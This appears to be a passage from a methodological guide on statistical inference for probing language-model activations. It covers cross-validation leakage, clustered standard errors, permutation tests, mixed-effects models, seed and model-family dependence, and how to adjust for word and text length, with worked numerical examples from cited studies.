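Researchers usually measure a probe's accuracy by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they divide the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. If they assign tokens to the parts at random, nearly every response will have tokens in both the training and test sets.

A researcher recorded the residual stream at layer 10 of R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, for every token in its responses to 50 exam questions, which gave more than 10,000 vectors. The researcher then trained a linear classifier to identify which response each vector came from. With ordinary five-fold cross-validation, its accuracy was over 90%, compared with about 2% for guessing. A random forest reached 65%.

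Suppose a probe is trained to predict from a model's activations whether its final answer will be wrong. Every token in a response has the same label, so if tokens from the same response appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by identifying the response and reproducing its label. If it does this for 90% of the test tokens and is right half the time on the rest, it will score about 95%, even if the labels were assigned by tossing a coin. With those random labels, it would score about 50% on new responses.

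Grouped cross-validation keeps all tokens from one response in the same fold, so the probe is always tested on responses it has not seen. The probe may still learn the peculiarities of individual responses during training, and extra tokens from the same responses can even make the probe worse. Using a single token from each response is a cruder solution that avoids the problems in both testing and training.

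Researchers in several studies have found this kind of leakage in their own results. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC close to 1 in a control that should have contained no signal. The researchers traced the score to identical or nearly identical activation vectors on both sides of the split, and grouping the duplicates removed the leak.

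Leakage can also push accuracy below chance. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) contains pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split put one text in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe tended to give the test text its partner's label, which was always wrong. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 and rose to 0.56 when the researchers kept both texts of each pair on the same side of the split.

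*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that overlap between training and test data inflated one probe's score and lowered another's. One early probe scored 84.5% because the test set contained exact negatives of training examples, which the probe was built to handle automatically. Another scored 21.75% because 74% of the test replies had a partner with the opposite label in the training set. The study recommends counting the groups that appear in both the training and test sets, a count that should be zero.

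Ordinary cross-validation sometimes gives nearly the same result as grouped cross-validation. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes for reasoning errors on five models, first with an ordinary split and then with all variants of a problem kept together. The AUROC values differed by at most 0.003. However, it is hard to know in advance whether the two methods will agree, and grouping takes almost no extra work.

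The right way to group the data depends on the claim. To test whether a probe works on new sentences, whole sentences must be held out, and to test whether it works on new templates, whole templates must be. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "man" or "woman". It holds out whole templates and keeps the two sentences in each pair together. For a concreteness probe, all sentences with the same noun belong in one group, because otherwise the probe can memorise the noun's rating.

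### Remedies for p-values and intervals

**Averaging within groups** is the simplest remedy, and it suits most experiments that need only one number per group. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) used 847 prompt pairs, many of which shared a cultural item. The researchers averaged the results for each item and ran an ordinary t-test on the 66 averages. The effects remained at least five standard errors from zero in all eight models. Averaging discards variation within groups, so it does not suit questions about that variation, such as whether an effect grows from the first token to the last.

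**Cluster-robust standard errors** suit regressions whose data fall into many groups, called clusters. The coefficients stay the same, but the standard error formula sums the prediction errors within each cluster before squaring them, so errors in the same direction add up. *Framing the Narrative* used a version that clusters by question and by persona at the same time. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and warns that with 11 to 20 models as clusters, a test at the 5% level produces false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

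**The cluster bootstrap** suits statistics without a convenient standard error formula, such as a difference between two AUROC values. The researcher draws whole clusters at random with replacement, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Resampling individual rows instead would treat rows from the same cluster as independent. With very few clusters, the intervals tend to be too narrow because every resample draws from the same few clusters. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes the cluster bootstrap.

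**Sign flips at cluster level** suit paired experiments, including most activation patching. The researcher computes the average difference between the two conditions for each prompt, then randomly flips the signs of these differences many times. If the intervention has no effect and the differences are symmetric around zero, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The p-value is the share of sign patterns, including the observed one, whose average across prompts is at least as far from zero as the observed average. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested its patching results this way, with 2,000 random sign patterns over 512 questions.

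The number of clusters limits how small this p-value can be. Five clusters have 32 sign patterns, and reversing all the signs gives an average just as far from zero, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With eight clusters it is about 0.008.

The choice of cluster can determine a test's result. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), which repeated an experiment three times with 13 models, reports that its overall evidence depends on this choice. Flipping signs separately for each model in each repetition gives 39 blocks. If the models within a repetition depend on each other, their signs must be flipped together. That leaves three blocks and eight sign patterns, so the p-value cannot be below 2/8, or 0.25.

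**Mixed-effects models** are regressions suited to data with several overlapping groupings, such as when every language model processes every noun in every template. Fixed effects are the quantities of interest, such as the difference between concrete and abstract nouns. Random effects describe how groups vary around the average. A random intercept for each noun allows some nouns to score consistently higher than others, and a random slope for each language model allows the effect to differ between models. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) applied this approach to 72 separately trained models, three for each of 24 conditions, with random intercepts for test items and training runs.

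A mixed model accounts only for the groupings the researcher includes. *TokEval* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), first used a random intercept for each language. This treated one tokenizer's results in different languages as independent, so the standard errors were unrealistically small. Clustering by tokenizer made them 1.05 to 2.77 times larger. With only 29 tokenizers, even the larger standard errors may be somewhat too small.

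Random slopes are often hard to fit in practice. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) began with every random slope that its design allowed and removed them until the fitting procedure worked, which left only random intercepts for the model, the training language and the evaluation language. An analysis with only random intercepts assumes that the effect is the same size in every group, and its p-value can be too small if the effect varies.

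### Which models a claim covers

The unit of analysis depends on how far the conclusion is meant to reach.

| Claim | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|
| This model encodes concreteness | Nouns |
| This way of training produces models that encode it | Training runs |
| These six models encode it | Nouns, with a separate estimate for each model |
| Language models in general encode it | Models, or families of related models |

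Ten thousand more nouns can make it almost certain that GPT-2 small encodes concreteness, but they add nothing about whether other models do.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six particular models. It analyses benchmark scores, but the effect of patching on each item could be analysed the same way. The models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, answered the same 1,497 exam questions in 14 subject clusters, with accuracies from 23.8% to 29.1%. A test for any difference among the six gave a p-value of 0.013 when it ignored the shared questions and 0.0005 when it compared the models question by question. Accounting for the shared questions strengthened the evidence because it removed the variation in question difficulty. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction for the number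 of tests, and three did afterwards.

In that study's mixed model, the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157 with a random intercept for subject alone. Adding an intercept for each question within its subject reduced it to 0.0130. Every model answered questions in every subject, so differences between subjects already largely cancelled out, and only the question intercepts accounted for the pairing of answers by question. With both intercepts, one of the three remaining pairs of models just missed the corrected cut-off, with a p-value of 0.0034 against 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes treats the six models as fixed effects, so the conclusions apply to those six.

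### Seeds and training runs

A random seed sets a network's starting weights and often the order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that behave alike but differ internally. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine seeds of each of four small Pythia models, looking for attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in every run, but their location varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same pattern for heads that help to interpret ambiguous words. A claim that a function belongs to a particular layer may therefore be true only of the run the researchers examined.

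The results of interpretability tools can also depend on the random seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that often fewer than half of a sparse autoencoder's features reappear after retraining with a new seed, although broader groups of related features may be more stable.

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much this variation matters when researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times with different seeds and recorded the 10,000 strongest links between features in two layers. The distance between two models was the proportion of links they did not share. The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original and 0.034 to 0.038 from one another. A researcher with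 only one fine-tuned model could not tell how much of the change another run would reproduce.

Chen and colleagues also proved a limit on the evidence from such reruns. Their null hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes the model no more than a rerun would, so the original model is statistically like one more run. With k fine-tuned runs, any of the k + 1 models could be the odd one out by chance, so the p-value cannot be below 1/(k + 1). With four runs, the p-value is at least 0.2 however large the effect, even though the runs form six pairs. Comparing two training methods requires fewer runs. If two methods with four runs each had the same effect, the probability that their distances from the original would fall into completely separate ranges is at most 2/70, or about 0.029. Chen and colleagues found such a separation between ordinary fine-tuning and a method that learns from preferred and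 rejected answers.

Resampling prompts cannot measure variation between training runs, because every resample uses the same models. Nadaf therefore added a term for differences between seeds to the intervals when comparing separately trained models.

### Model families and claims about language models in general

Models from one developer often share training data, architecture and tokenizer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or the same architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answer. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), differences between families accounted for 56.8% of the variance in the internal property it measured, though including families with only one member inflates that figure. If the true share were about that large, 12 models in four families of three would have a design effect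 of 1 + 2 × 0.568, or about 2.1, and would provide as much information as between five and six independent models.

A correlation across models can come entirely from differences between model families. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested whether measurements of the activations in 21 models predict how well abilities transfer between languages. One measurement had a rank correlation of 0.839 with transfer, and the usual p-value was below 0.001. When the researchers shuffled the transfer scores only within families, the p-value rose to 0.405. Another measurement, with a correlation of 0.901, remained significant under the same shuffle (p = 0.014). The p-value of 0.405 does not rule out a relationship within families for the first measurement, because shuffling within small families has little statistical power.

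For a general claim, the researcher can compute one estimate per model and test whether the average differs from zero. Suppose that two models from each of four families give these correlations between a probe's predictions and concreteness, after adjustment for word length: 0.16 and 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06, 0.01 and −0.01. The average is 0.0825, and a t-test on the eight values gives a p-value of 0.006. But the two models in each family are nearly copies of each other, and a t-test on the four family averages gives a p-value of 0.08. A simpler summary is the number of models in which the effect has the expected sign, though this evidence is also weaker when the models are related. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports the expected sign in 11 out of 12 models for an effect of concreteness among reliably rated words.

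With more models, a mixed-effects regression can include model family directly. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, gives each family a random intercept and a random slope for model size, so families can differ in their average accuracy and in how much accuracy improves with size.

Even a correct test across families generalises only to models like those in the sample. Trott points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because developers built them for particular research or commercial purposes. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) studied five families and reports p-values as low as 0.00006 from sign flips over 15 clusters, but states that these are not tests over a population of model families.

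A few models can be enough to refute a universal claim. In Bayram's study, retrieval heads had a lower weight measure than other heads in Qwen2.5-7B and a higher one in OLMo-2-7B. Both differences had p-values below 0.001 when labels were shuffled within layers, so the relation is very unlikely to have the same direction in every language model. The study's four models were too few to show whether architecture, training data or tokenizer caused the direction to differ.

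## Adjusting for word length in the analysis

Counting independent observations correctly does not remove a confound. Even with ten thousand independent nouns, the predictions of a probe that used only word length would still correlate with concreteness. Researchers can choose words and texts so that length cannot affect the result, or they can measure length and adjust for it afterwards. Adjustment needs no new data, but it removes length's influence only to the extent that the length measure and the statistical model capture it.

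### Letters, tokens per word and tokens per text

Longer words tend to be rarer, so adjusting for the number of letters may remove only part of an effect of frequency. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, controlling for length shrank the estimated effect of concreteness in phrases from −0.252 to −0.181, and controlling for word frequency shrank it to −0.146. Among single words, controlling for frequency barely changed the estimate, from −0.085 to −0.091.

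The number of tokens in a word depends on the model's tokenizer, so "apartment" may be one token in one model and three in another. If researchers average the vectors of a word's tokens, the result for a long word blends several pieces. If they use only the last token's vector, the result for "enlightenment" may mostly represent "ment", an ending that many abstract nouns share.

Longer texts contain more of almost everything, including verbs, names and factual claims, and models encode text length. *LARFT* (2026) reports that probes could read the length of a finished response from its last token with high accuracy from layer 2 onwards, and *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that a linear probe can predict how much of a response is still to come. A probe trained to detect another property can therefore easily detect length instead. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) initially compared mathematics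 problems with short factual questions, and the number of tokens alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.994.

Some measures combine the vectors of all the tokens in a text, which can make the result depend on the text's length. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), even an untrained GPT-2 XL helped to predict people's brain responses to sentences. The researchers summed the network's activations over each sentence's tokens. Its feed-forward layers turn inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so the sum grows with every token and encodes the sentence's length. Once the analysis included sentence length and position in the passage, the untrained network did not significantly improve the predictions anywhere in the brain after correction for the number of tests.

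Averaging the vectors stops this growth but does not remove the effect of length. Suppose every token's vector has a part that all tokens share, with a squared length of 1, and an independent part with a squared length of 4. Averaging n tokens keeps the shared part and reduces the squared length of the independent part to 4/n. The cosine similarity of two texts of n tokens each, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction, is then about 1 / (1 + 4/n). That is 0.5 for texts of 4 tokens and 0.96 for texts of 100, whatever the texts are about. This may be why a diversity measure in *Spokes* (2026), a study of how to choose varied training data, favoured short texts. The texts it selected averaged 827 tokens, compared with 1,230 in a random sample.

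Measures computed from a matrix with one row per token have a similar problem. *Rift* (2026) used such a measure to compare honest prompts with longer prompts that told a model to lie. The value for lies was 1.489 times the value for honest prompts, and 1.326 times after the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length. Length therefore accounted for about a third of the excess over 1. After padding, the measure still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly on all 20 facts.

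| Kind of length | How it affects the measurement | Usual adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in a word | Goes with frequency, spelling and origin | One value per word, the same for every model |
| Tokens in a word | Changes which vectors the researcher averages or reads | A separate count for each model's tokenizer |
| Tokens in a text | Affects sums, averages, matrices and token positions | The length of the whole input, or comparisons at equal length |

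### Partial correlation

The partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after the part predictable from a third is removed from both. Call the probe's output x, the target y and length z. Then

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

The product r_xz × r_yz is the correlation that x and y would have if length were their only link. Suppose the output and the target correlate at 0.60, and their correlations with length are 0.70 and 0.80. Length alone would then produce a correlation of 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, which is 0.04 less than the observed value. Dividing this difference by √(0.51 × 0.36), or about 0.43, gives a partial correlation of 0.09. With 200 nouns, the original correlation has a p-value far below one in a million. The partial correlation has a p-value of about 0.19 and a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.23.

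When length is this closely related to both variables, small changes in the correlations can greatly change the partial correlation. If the probe's output correlated with length at 0.60 instead of 0.70, the partial correlation would be 0.25, and at 0.75 it would be zero. Very strong correlations are much less sensitive to such changes. Ghosh and Jiang's concreteness probe correlated with human ratings at 0.98. If those ratings correlate with length at −0.36, as imageability did in Reilly and colleagues' data, the partial correlation is at least about 0.977, whatever the probe's correlation with length.

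The researcher also has to decide which variable to control for. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) proposed a confidence score based on how strongly a model favours one option for the first token of its answer. To check whether the score merely tracked answer length, they correlated the two across three models and two sets of questions, and found correlations from −0.11 to −0.25. Wrong answers tend to be both longer and less confident, so they then removed the effect of correctness from both the score and the length. On one set of questions the correlations shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04, but on the other they stayed at about −0.18 for two of the three models.

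This analysis tests whether correctness explains the link between confidence and length. Testing whether the score adds to length in predicting correctness would require controlling for length instead. The score probably does add information, because it correlates only weakly with length.

### Residuals and covariates

A researcher can also compute the same partial correlation by residualising the probe's output and the target, then correlating the two sets of residuals. Residualising a variable here means regressing it on length and keeping the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values. Residualising only one variable gives a different quantity, the semipartial correlation. In the example above, adjusting only the probe's output gives 0.06, and adjusting only the target gives 0.07.

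A regression that predicts the target from the probe's output and length gives the same p-value as the partial correlation. Adding more control variables (covariates) to a regression is also easy. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), for instance, includes word frequency and length when predicting the age at which children learn Spanish nouns.

Residualising can also be applied to activations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested whether a probe could predict, before a 4-billion-parameter model began to write a program, whether the program would pass its tests. The data were 444 programming tasks. Di Cicco took the 2,560-dimensional activation vector at the end of each prompt, regressed every dimension on the number of tokens in the prompt, and subtracted the predicted values. The regressions used only the training part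 of each split, since fitting them on all the data would have let the test tasks influence the probe's inputs.

The probe's AUROC was 0.881 before the adjustment and 0.842 after it. A model using only prompt length reached 0.657, and three more flexible length-only models did no better. The gap between the probe and these models is stronger evidence than the small drop that the probe uses more than length. Subtracting a straight-line prediction can leave nonlinear traces of length in the activations, but a probe that used only those traces should not score much above 0.657. The adjustment does not rule out that the probe uses other properties of the prompt, such as the type of problem.

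When a score falls after residualising, the cause may be the loss of length information or simply the loss of some of the activations' variation. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which removed the information in simple word vectors from a model's activations, used two controls that would also work for length. One removes random directions that account for the same amount of variance. The other repeats the procedure after assigning the word vectors to the wrong items. If either control lowers the score by the same amount, the original drop can't be attributed to the removed variable specifically.

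After adjusting for length, it is also useful to check whether any length information remains. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that deleting the direction a probe uses does not remove the information, because a new probe can find it elsewhere in the activations. The researcher can therefore train a new probe, preferably a flexible one, and test whether it can still predict length.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predict activations from a list of features, rather than features from activations. They leave out one set of features at a time and record how much the prediction error rises. Removing features that overlap with the remaining ones raises the error little, so the method accounts for several correlated features at once. In models of text and speech, grammar and word meaning each contributed something the other did not. But the grammatical features included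 the number of words in the sentence and the position of the word, so their contribution combines grammar with length.

### Counting the propositions in a sentence

Proposition counts are hard to adjust for length because they depend on it so heavily. A proposition is a minimal unit of meaning, and a sentence such as "The old bridge, built in 1890, collapsed" contains several. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, asked whether a sentence embedding, the single vector a model produces for a whole sentence, contains this count. They used 6,093 sentences from the English Wikipedia, which three people had each divided into propositions. The sentences averaged 4.18 propositions, and the number of propositions in a sentence correlated with its number of tokens at 0.749.

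Li and colleagues took embeddings from MiniLM, a small model from 2021, and from two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, released in 2025. For each model, they trained a linear probe on 5,062 sentences and tested it on 539 others. They compared the probes with three simple counters. The first counts tokens, the second (CPIDR) estimates the number of ideas from parts of speech, and the third counts verbs and nouns that describe events.

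They evaluated each predictor in three ways. The raw score is its rank correlation with the human count, and the adjusted score is the partial rank correlation controlling for token count. The third measure is how often the predictor gave the higher value to the sentence with more propositions, across all 2,341 pairs of test sentences with the same number of tokens but different proposition counts. Random guessing would be right half the time.

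| Predictor | Raw correlation | After removing token count | Equal-length pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on MiniLM | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Probe on Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Probe on Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |
| Token count | 0.810 | −0.042 | always tied |
| CPIDR | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Verbs and event nouns | 0.570 | −0.064 | 48.3% |

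Token count has a higher raw correlation than two of the three probes. After the adjustment, only the probes keep a positive correlation. (The −0.042 for token count is meaningless, because removing a variable from itself leaves nothing to correlate.) CPIDR's raw correlation of 0.659 looked respectable, but it does worse than guessing on sentences of equal length.

The test on equal-length pairs is the most convincing of the three, because it does not depend on how the count changes with length. If two sentences both have 22 tokens, no function of token count can tell them apart. But the published confidence intervals for this test are probably too narrow. Li and colleagues resampled pairs, which are not independent because each sentence appears in almost nine pairs on average. Resampling sentences would be better, although the interval around 67% would probably still exclude chance. Equal-length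 sentences can also differ in other visible ways, such as the number of commas, so the result does not show that the embeddings represent propositions as such.

The annotators' counts correlated with one another at 0.735. All three probes have higher raw correlations, but Li and colleagues conclude only that the probes match human agreement. The reported difference of 0.032 between probe and annotators has a confidence interval from −0.012 to 0.073, which includes zero. The comparison also favours the probes, because they were predicting a checked reference count, while the annotators' figure compares two noisy counts. The probes were least accurate on long sentences, undercounting by an average of 1.5 to 2.3 propositions in the longest tenth (48 to 98 tokens).

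Exact pairing can exclude most of a dataset. When Nabi paired mathematics problems with factual questions of nearly the same length, only 20 examples were left. Nabi then drew on more datasets and balanced the two groups within bands of ten tokens, which gave 400 examples. The AUROC for length alone fell from 0.994 to 0.66, so length still partly distinguished the groups. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts still reached 0.991, because matching on length does not control for vocabulary.

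### The retracted pilot

Li and colleagues had first run a pilot on 48 sentences, but they retracted its results and explain why in the paper. The pilot suggested that the 2021 model's embeddings contained little information about proposition counts, with a partial correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.58 for a modern model. The embeddings also seemed to need whitening, a transformation that makes the dimensions uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Without it, the modern model's partial correlation was only 0.44.

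The pilot used leave-one-out cross-validation, in which the probe trains on 47 sentences and predicts the remaining one, until each of the 48 has been held out once. But the researchers computed the whitening from all 48 sentences, including the held-out one. The vectors also had many more dimensions than there were sentences, so a probe could fit its training data perfectly.

Whitening usually begins by subtracting the average vector, after which the vectors add up to zero. As a simplified example, suppose three sentences have proposition counts of 2, 4 and 9, and the researcher also subtracts their average, 5, to get −3, −1 and 4. The third vector is now minus the sum of the other two, so a linear probe that fits the first two sentences exactly will predict −(−3 − 1) = 4 for the third. That prediction is correct even if the vectors contain no information about propositions.

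The main study used thousands of training sentences and computed the whitening only from them. Its results reversed all three conclusions from the pilot. The 2021 model had the highest partial correlation, and whitening barely changed that correlation. Whitening lowered the larger Qwen model's score from 0.455 to 0.348. Adjusting for length had not revealed the error in the pilot, because the leaked counts included the part that length does not predict.

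### Adjusting a table of distances

In representational similarity analysis, each observation is a pair of words, so length must also be measured for each pair. The usual method is to build a table of the differences in length between every two words, then use a partial correlation to remove the effect of those differences from both of the tables being compared.

Iaia and colleagues adjusted for word length in their study of 40 German nouns. They built a table of differences in concreteness ratings and adjusted for three other tables, based on word length, word frequency and spelling neighbourhood. They measured spelling neighbourhood by how many letters must change to turn a word into its 20 closest neighbours. After the adjustment, the table of human similarity judgements still correlated with concreteness at 0.53, and the results for the five language models barely changed.

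| Model | Correlation with concreteness | After removing length, frequency and spelling neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| word2vec | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| BERT base | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| BERT large | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Iaia and colleagues had chosen concrete and abstract nouns with similar lengths, between 5 and 9 letters, and the models' tables correlated with length at no more than 0.08. This choice of words left little for the adjustment to remove, so the study cannot show how well the adjustment would perform on an ordinary sample of nouns.

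They also removed each property from the word vectors themselves, using regressions fitted to several hundred other words. Removing concreteness lowered the models' agreement with the human judgements by 20.6% on average. Removing length, frequency or spelling neighbourhood never lowered it by as much as 7.6%. Again, length varied too little for us to expect a large effect.

GPT-2 was the exception. Its table did not correlate significantly with concreteness, but after adjustment it did correlate with length and spelling neighbourhood. The study used only the vectors that GPT-2 looks up before its first layer, and averaged them when a word had several tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-2 represents concreteness in later layers, and the averaging may have contributed to the correlation with length.

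A table of length differences would not fully correct for such averaging. By the arithmetic given earlier, two words with many tokens each will have similar vectors and two words with one token each will not, but the length difference is zero in both cases. A second table, with the combined length of each pair, would distinguish them.

The 780 pairs come from only 40 words, and each word appears in 39 of them. The study's significance levels match a calculation that treats the pairs as independent, so they probably overstate the evidence. The standard alternative is the Mantel test, which *Identification of genes associated with complex traits* describes. It shuffles the rows and columns of one table together, so each shuffled table keeps the dependence between pairs. A partial Mantel test also controls for a third table, as *Global analysis of gene expression and projection target correlations*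 did with the physical distance between sites in the mouse brain. *Genome-wide SNPs reveal the drivers of gene flow in an urban population*, a study of mosquitoes, notes that partial Mantel tests can produce too many false positives and uses simulations to check for them.

### Curved relations

Most adjustments assume that a variable changes by the same amount with each extra letter or token, but people's reading times do not change this way. *Slower Perception Followed by Faster Lexical Decision in Longer Words* reviews research in which people recognised English words faster as length increased from 3 to 6 letters, and more slowly as it increased beyond 8.

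A linear adjustment can miss such a relation completely. For example, if a word list has equal numbers of words of each length from 3 to 9 letters, and two variables both equal the squared difference between a word's length and 6, the variables correlate perfectly with each other but have no linear correlation with length. Their partial correlation controlling for length is therefore still 1, even though length fully determines both. Using ranks, as Li and colleagues did, helps when a relation curves but keeps rising, but not when it changes direction.

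Activations can also represent length along a curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along curves in activation space. A single direction cannot capture a curve, so subtracting a linear effect of length would leave much of this information in place.

The effect of length may also depend on another variable. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) studied how well models follow instructions about long word lists. Near the beginning of an answer, doubling the list's length lowered the log-odds of success by 1.4 to 1.8, but deep in the answer it had almost no effect. A statistical model that added an effect of length to an effect of position could not fit this pattern, so the researchers estimated a separate value for each combination of length and position.

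A plot of the residuals against length will usually show a curve. The simplest remedy is to replace the length variable with categories, such as one for each number of letters, which allows a relation of any shape. This requires more data, but most studies of language models can easily collect more.

Removing a confound from the features can add information about it. If a feature is always 0 or 1, subtracting 0.01 times the word's length produces values such as 0.95 and 0.93, from which a flexible probe can recover the length exactly. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *Confound-leakage*. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, the researchers expected predictions to worsen after they removed age, sex and education, but the predictions improved slightly. They attribute this to leakage, which is most likely when the confound is strongly related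 to the target and there are many features. Both conditions are common in probing, so a score that rises after adjustment for length is a reason to suspect leakage.

### A poorly measured confound

Adjusting for an inaccurate measure of a confound leaves part of the confound in place. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data in which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49 over 120 days. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which were only loosely related to the temperature, reduced it only to 0.33 (p < 0.001). This false effect was significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

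A larger sample makes the problem worse, because it makes the leftover correlation easier to detect. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects the true quantity. With a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider good, the false positive rate was 7% in one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios with 30 observations. It was 25% in another scenario with much weaker correlations but 30,000 observations, a sample size common in interpretability studies.

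Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that the false positive rate is highest at moderate reliability, which would mean that a fairly good measure could produce more false positives than a very bad one. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this to the assumption that the predictor and the confound are equally unreliable. When only the confound is measured with error, a better measure of it always leaves a smaller false correlation.

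A length count can be a noisy measure of the true confound, even though a computer counts letters and tokens without error. For example, the number of tokens may affect the activations while the researcher adjusts for the number of letters. The same problem arises if the true confound is how often a word appeared in the model's training data and the researcher adjusts for its frequency in another collection of texts. An estimate that keeps shrinking as the researcher substitutes better measures is a warning sign of this problem.

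### Length as part of the mechanism

Adjusting for word length can also remove part of the effect under study. Gurnee and colleagues showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to insert a line break by adding up the lengths of the tokens in the line and estimating the distance to the margin. A study of line breaks that controlled for the number of characters would remove the quantity the model uses.

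Epidemiologists call this overadjustment. *Not always towards the null* explains that it usually involves adjusting for a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. This can make the effect look larger as well as smaller. If a cause raises an outcome by 0.3 directly and lowers it by 0.2 through a mediator, its total effect is 0.1, but adjusting for the mediator makes it appear to be 0.3.

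*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes an attempt to recover the steps of a model's hidden calculation from its activations while it produced filler text. To remove patterns common to all examples, the researchers subtracted each possible word's average score. This raised accuracy from 73.8% to 82.4% when the filler was a row of dots, but lowered it from 90.6% to 79.1% in one test where the filler was counting, because the digits were often part of both the calculation and the filler.

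Response length needs particular care, because the response comes after whatever the researcher is studying. Suppose uncertainty and technical subjects both lead a model to write more. Among responses of equal length, those on nontechnical subjects will then tend to be more uncertain, even if subject and uncertainty are unrelated overall. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* advises against adjusting for such a common effect, which statisticians call a collider. Prompt length does not have this problem, because it is fixed before the model runs.

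Statistical tests can't distinguish a confound from a mediator, because the same correlations fit both. Researchers have to decide which one word length is from what they know about how the data arose, and whether to adjust for it depends on the claim. A language model might use a word's length as a clue to its concreteness, as people do in Reilly and colleagues' experiment. Adjusting for length would then remove part of the model's estimate of concreteness, but it would still be the right analysis for testing whether the model has information about concreteness beyond what length provides.

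### Variables that are almost inseparable

Some word properties are so closely related to length that researchers cannot separate their effects from those of length in the data. *Intact word processing in developmental prosopagnosia*, which tested reading in people who have difficulty recognising faces, used words of 3, 5 and 7 letters. These had an average of 13, 2.25 and 0.2 neighbours (words with nearly the same spelling), respectively. The researchers could match the word groups on frequency but not on number of neighbours, because hardly any long words have many.

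The variance inflation factor measures how much such overlap increases the variance of a predictor's estimated coefficient. It equals 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the predictor's variance that the other predictors account for. In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (2026), the frequency and predictability of phrases correlated at up to 0.34, which gives a factor of 1.13 and hardly affects the estimates. In the 40 nouns used by Iaia and colleagues, concreteness and imageability correlated at 0.93, which would give a factor of 7.4 and make standard errors about 2.7 times as large. Removing imageability from the word vectors also significantly changed the agreement with human judgements for every model except word2vec, so it is hard to attribute the effect to concreteness alone with these nouns.

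When variables are too strongly correlated to separate their effects, the confidence intervals are usually wide and the estimates change sign when the researcher adds or drops a few words. In that case it is better to report how much the variables explain together than how much each explains separately.

### When a large drop is a warning

As a rule of thumb, if a crude control reduces an effect by a third to a half, the confound may explain all of it, and a better control might remove the rest. In the ice cream example, controlling for the noisy ratings reduced a wholly spurious correlation by about a third.

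The size of the drop depends on how good the control is. Suppose that a probe's output and its target each correlate with the true confound at 0.70 and have no other connection, so their raw correlation is 0.49. The formula for partial correlation gives these results for controls of different reliability:

| Reliability of the control | Remaining correlation | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 5% |
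| 0.40 | 0.37 | 25% |
| 0.64 | 0.26 | 48% |
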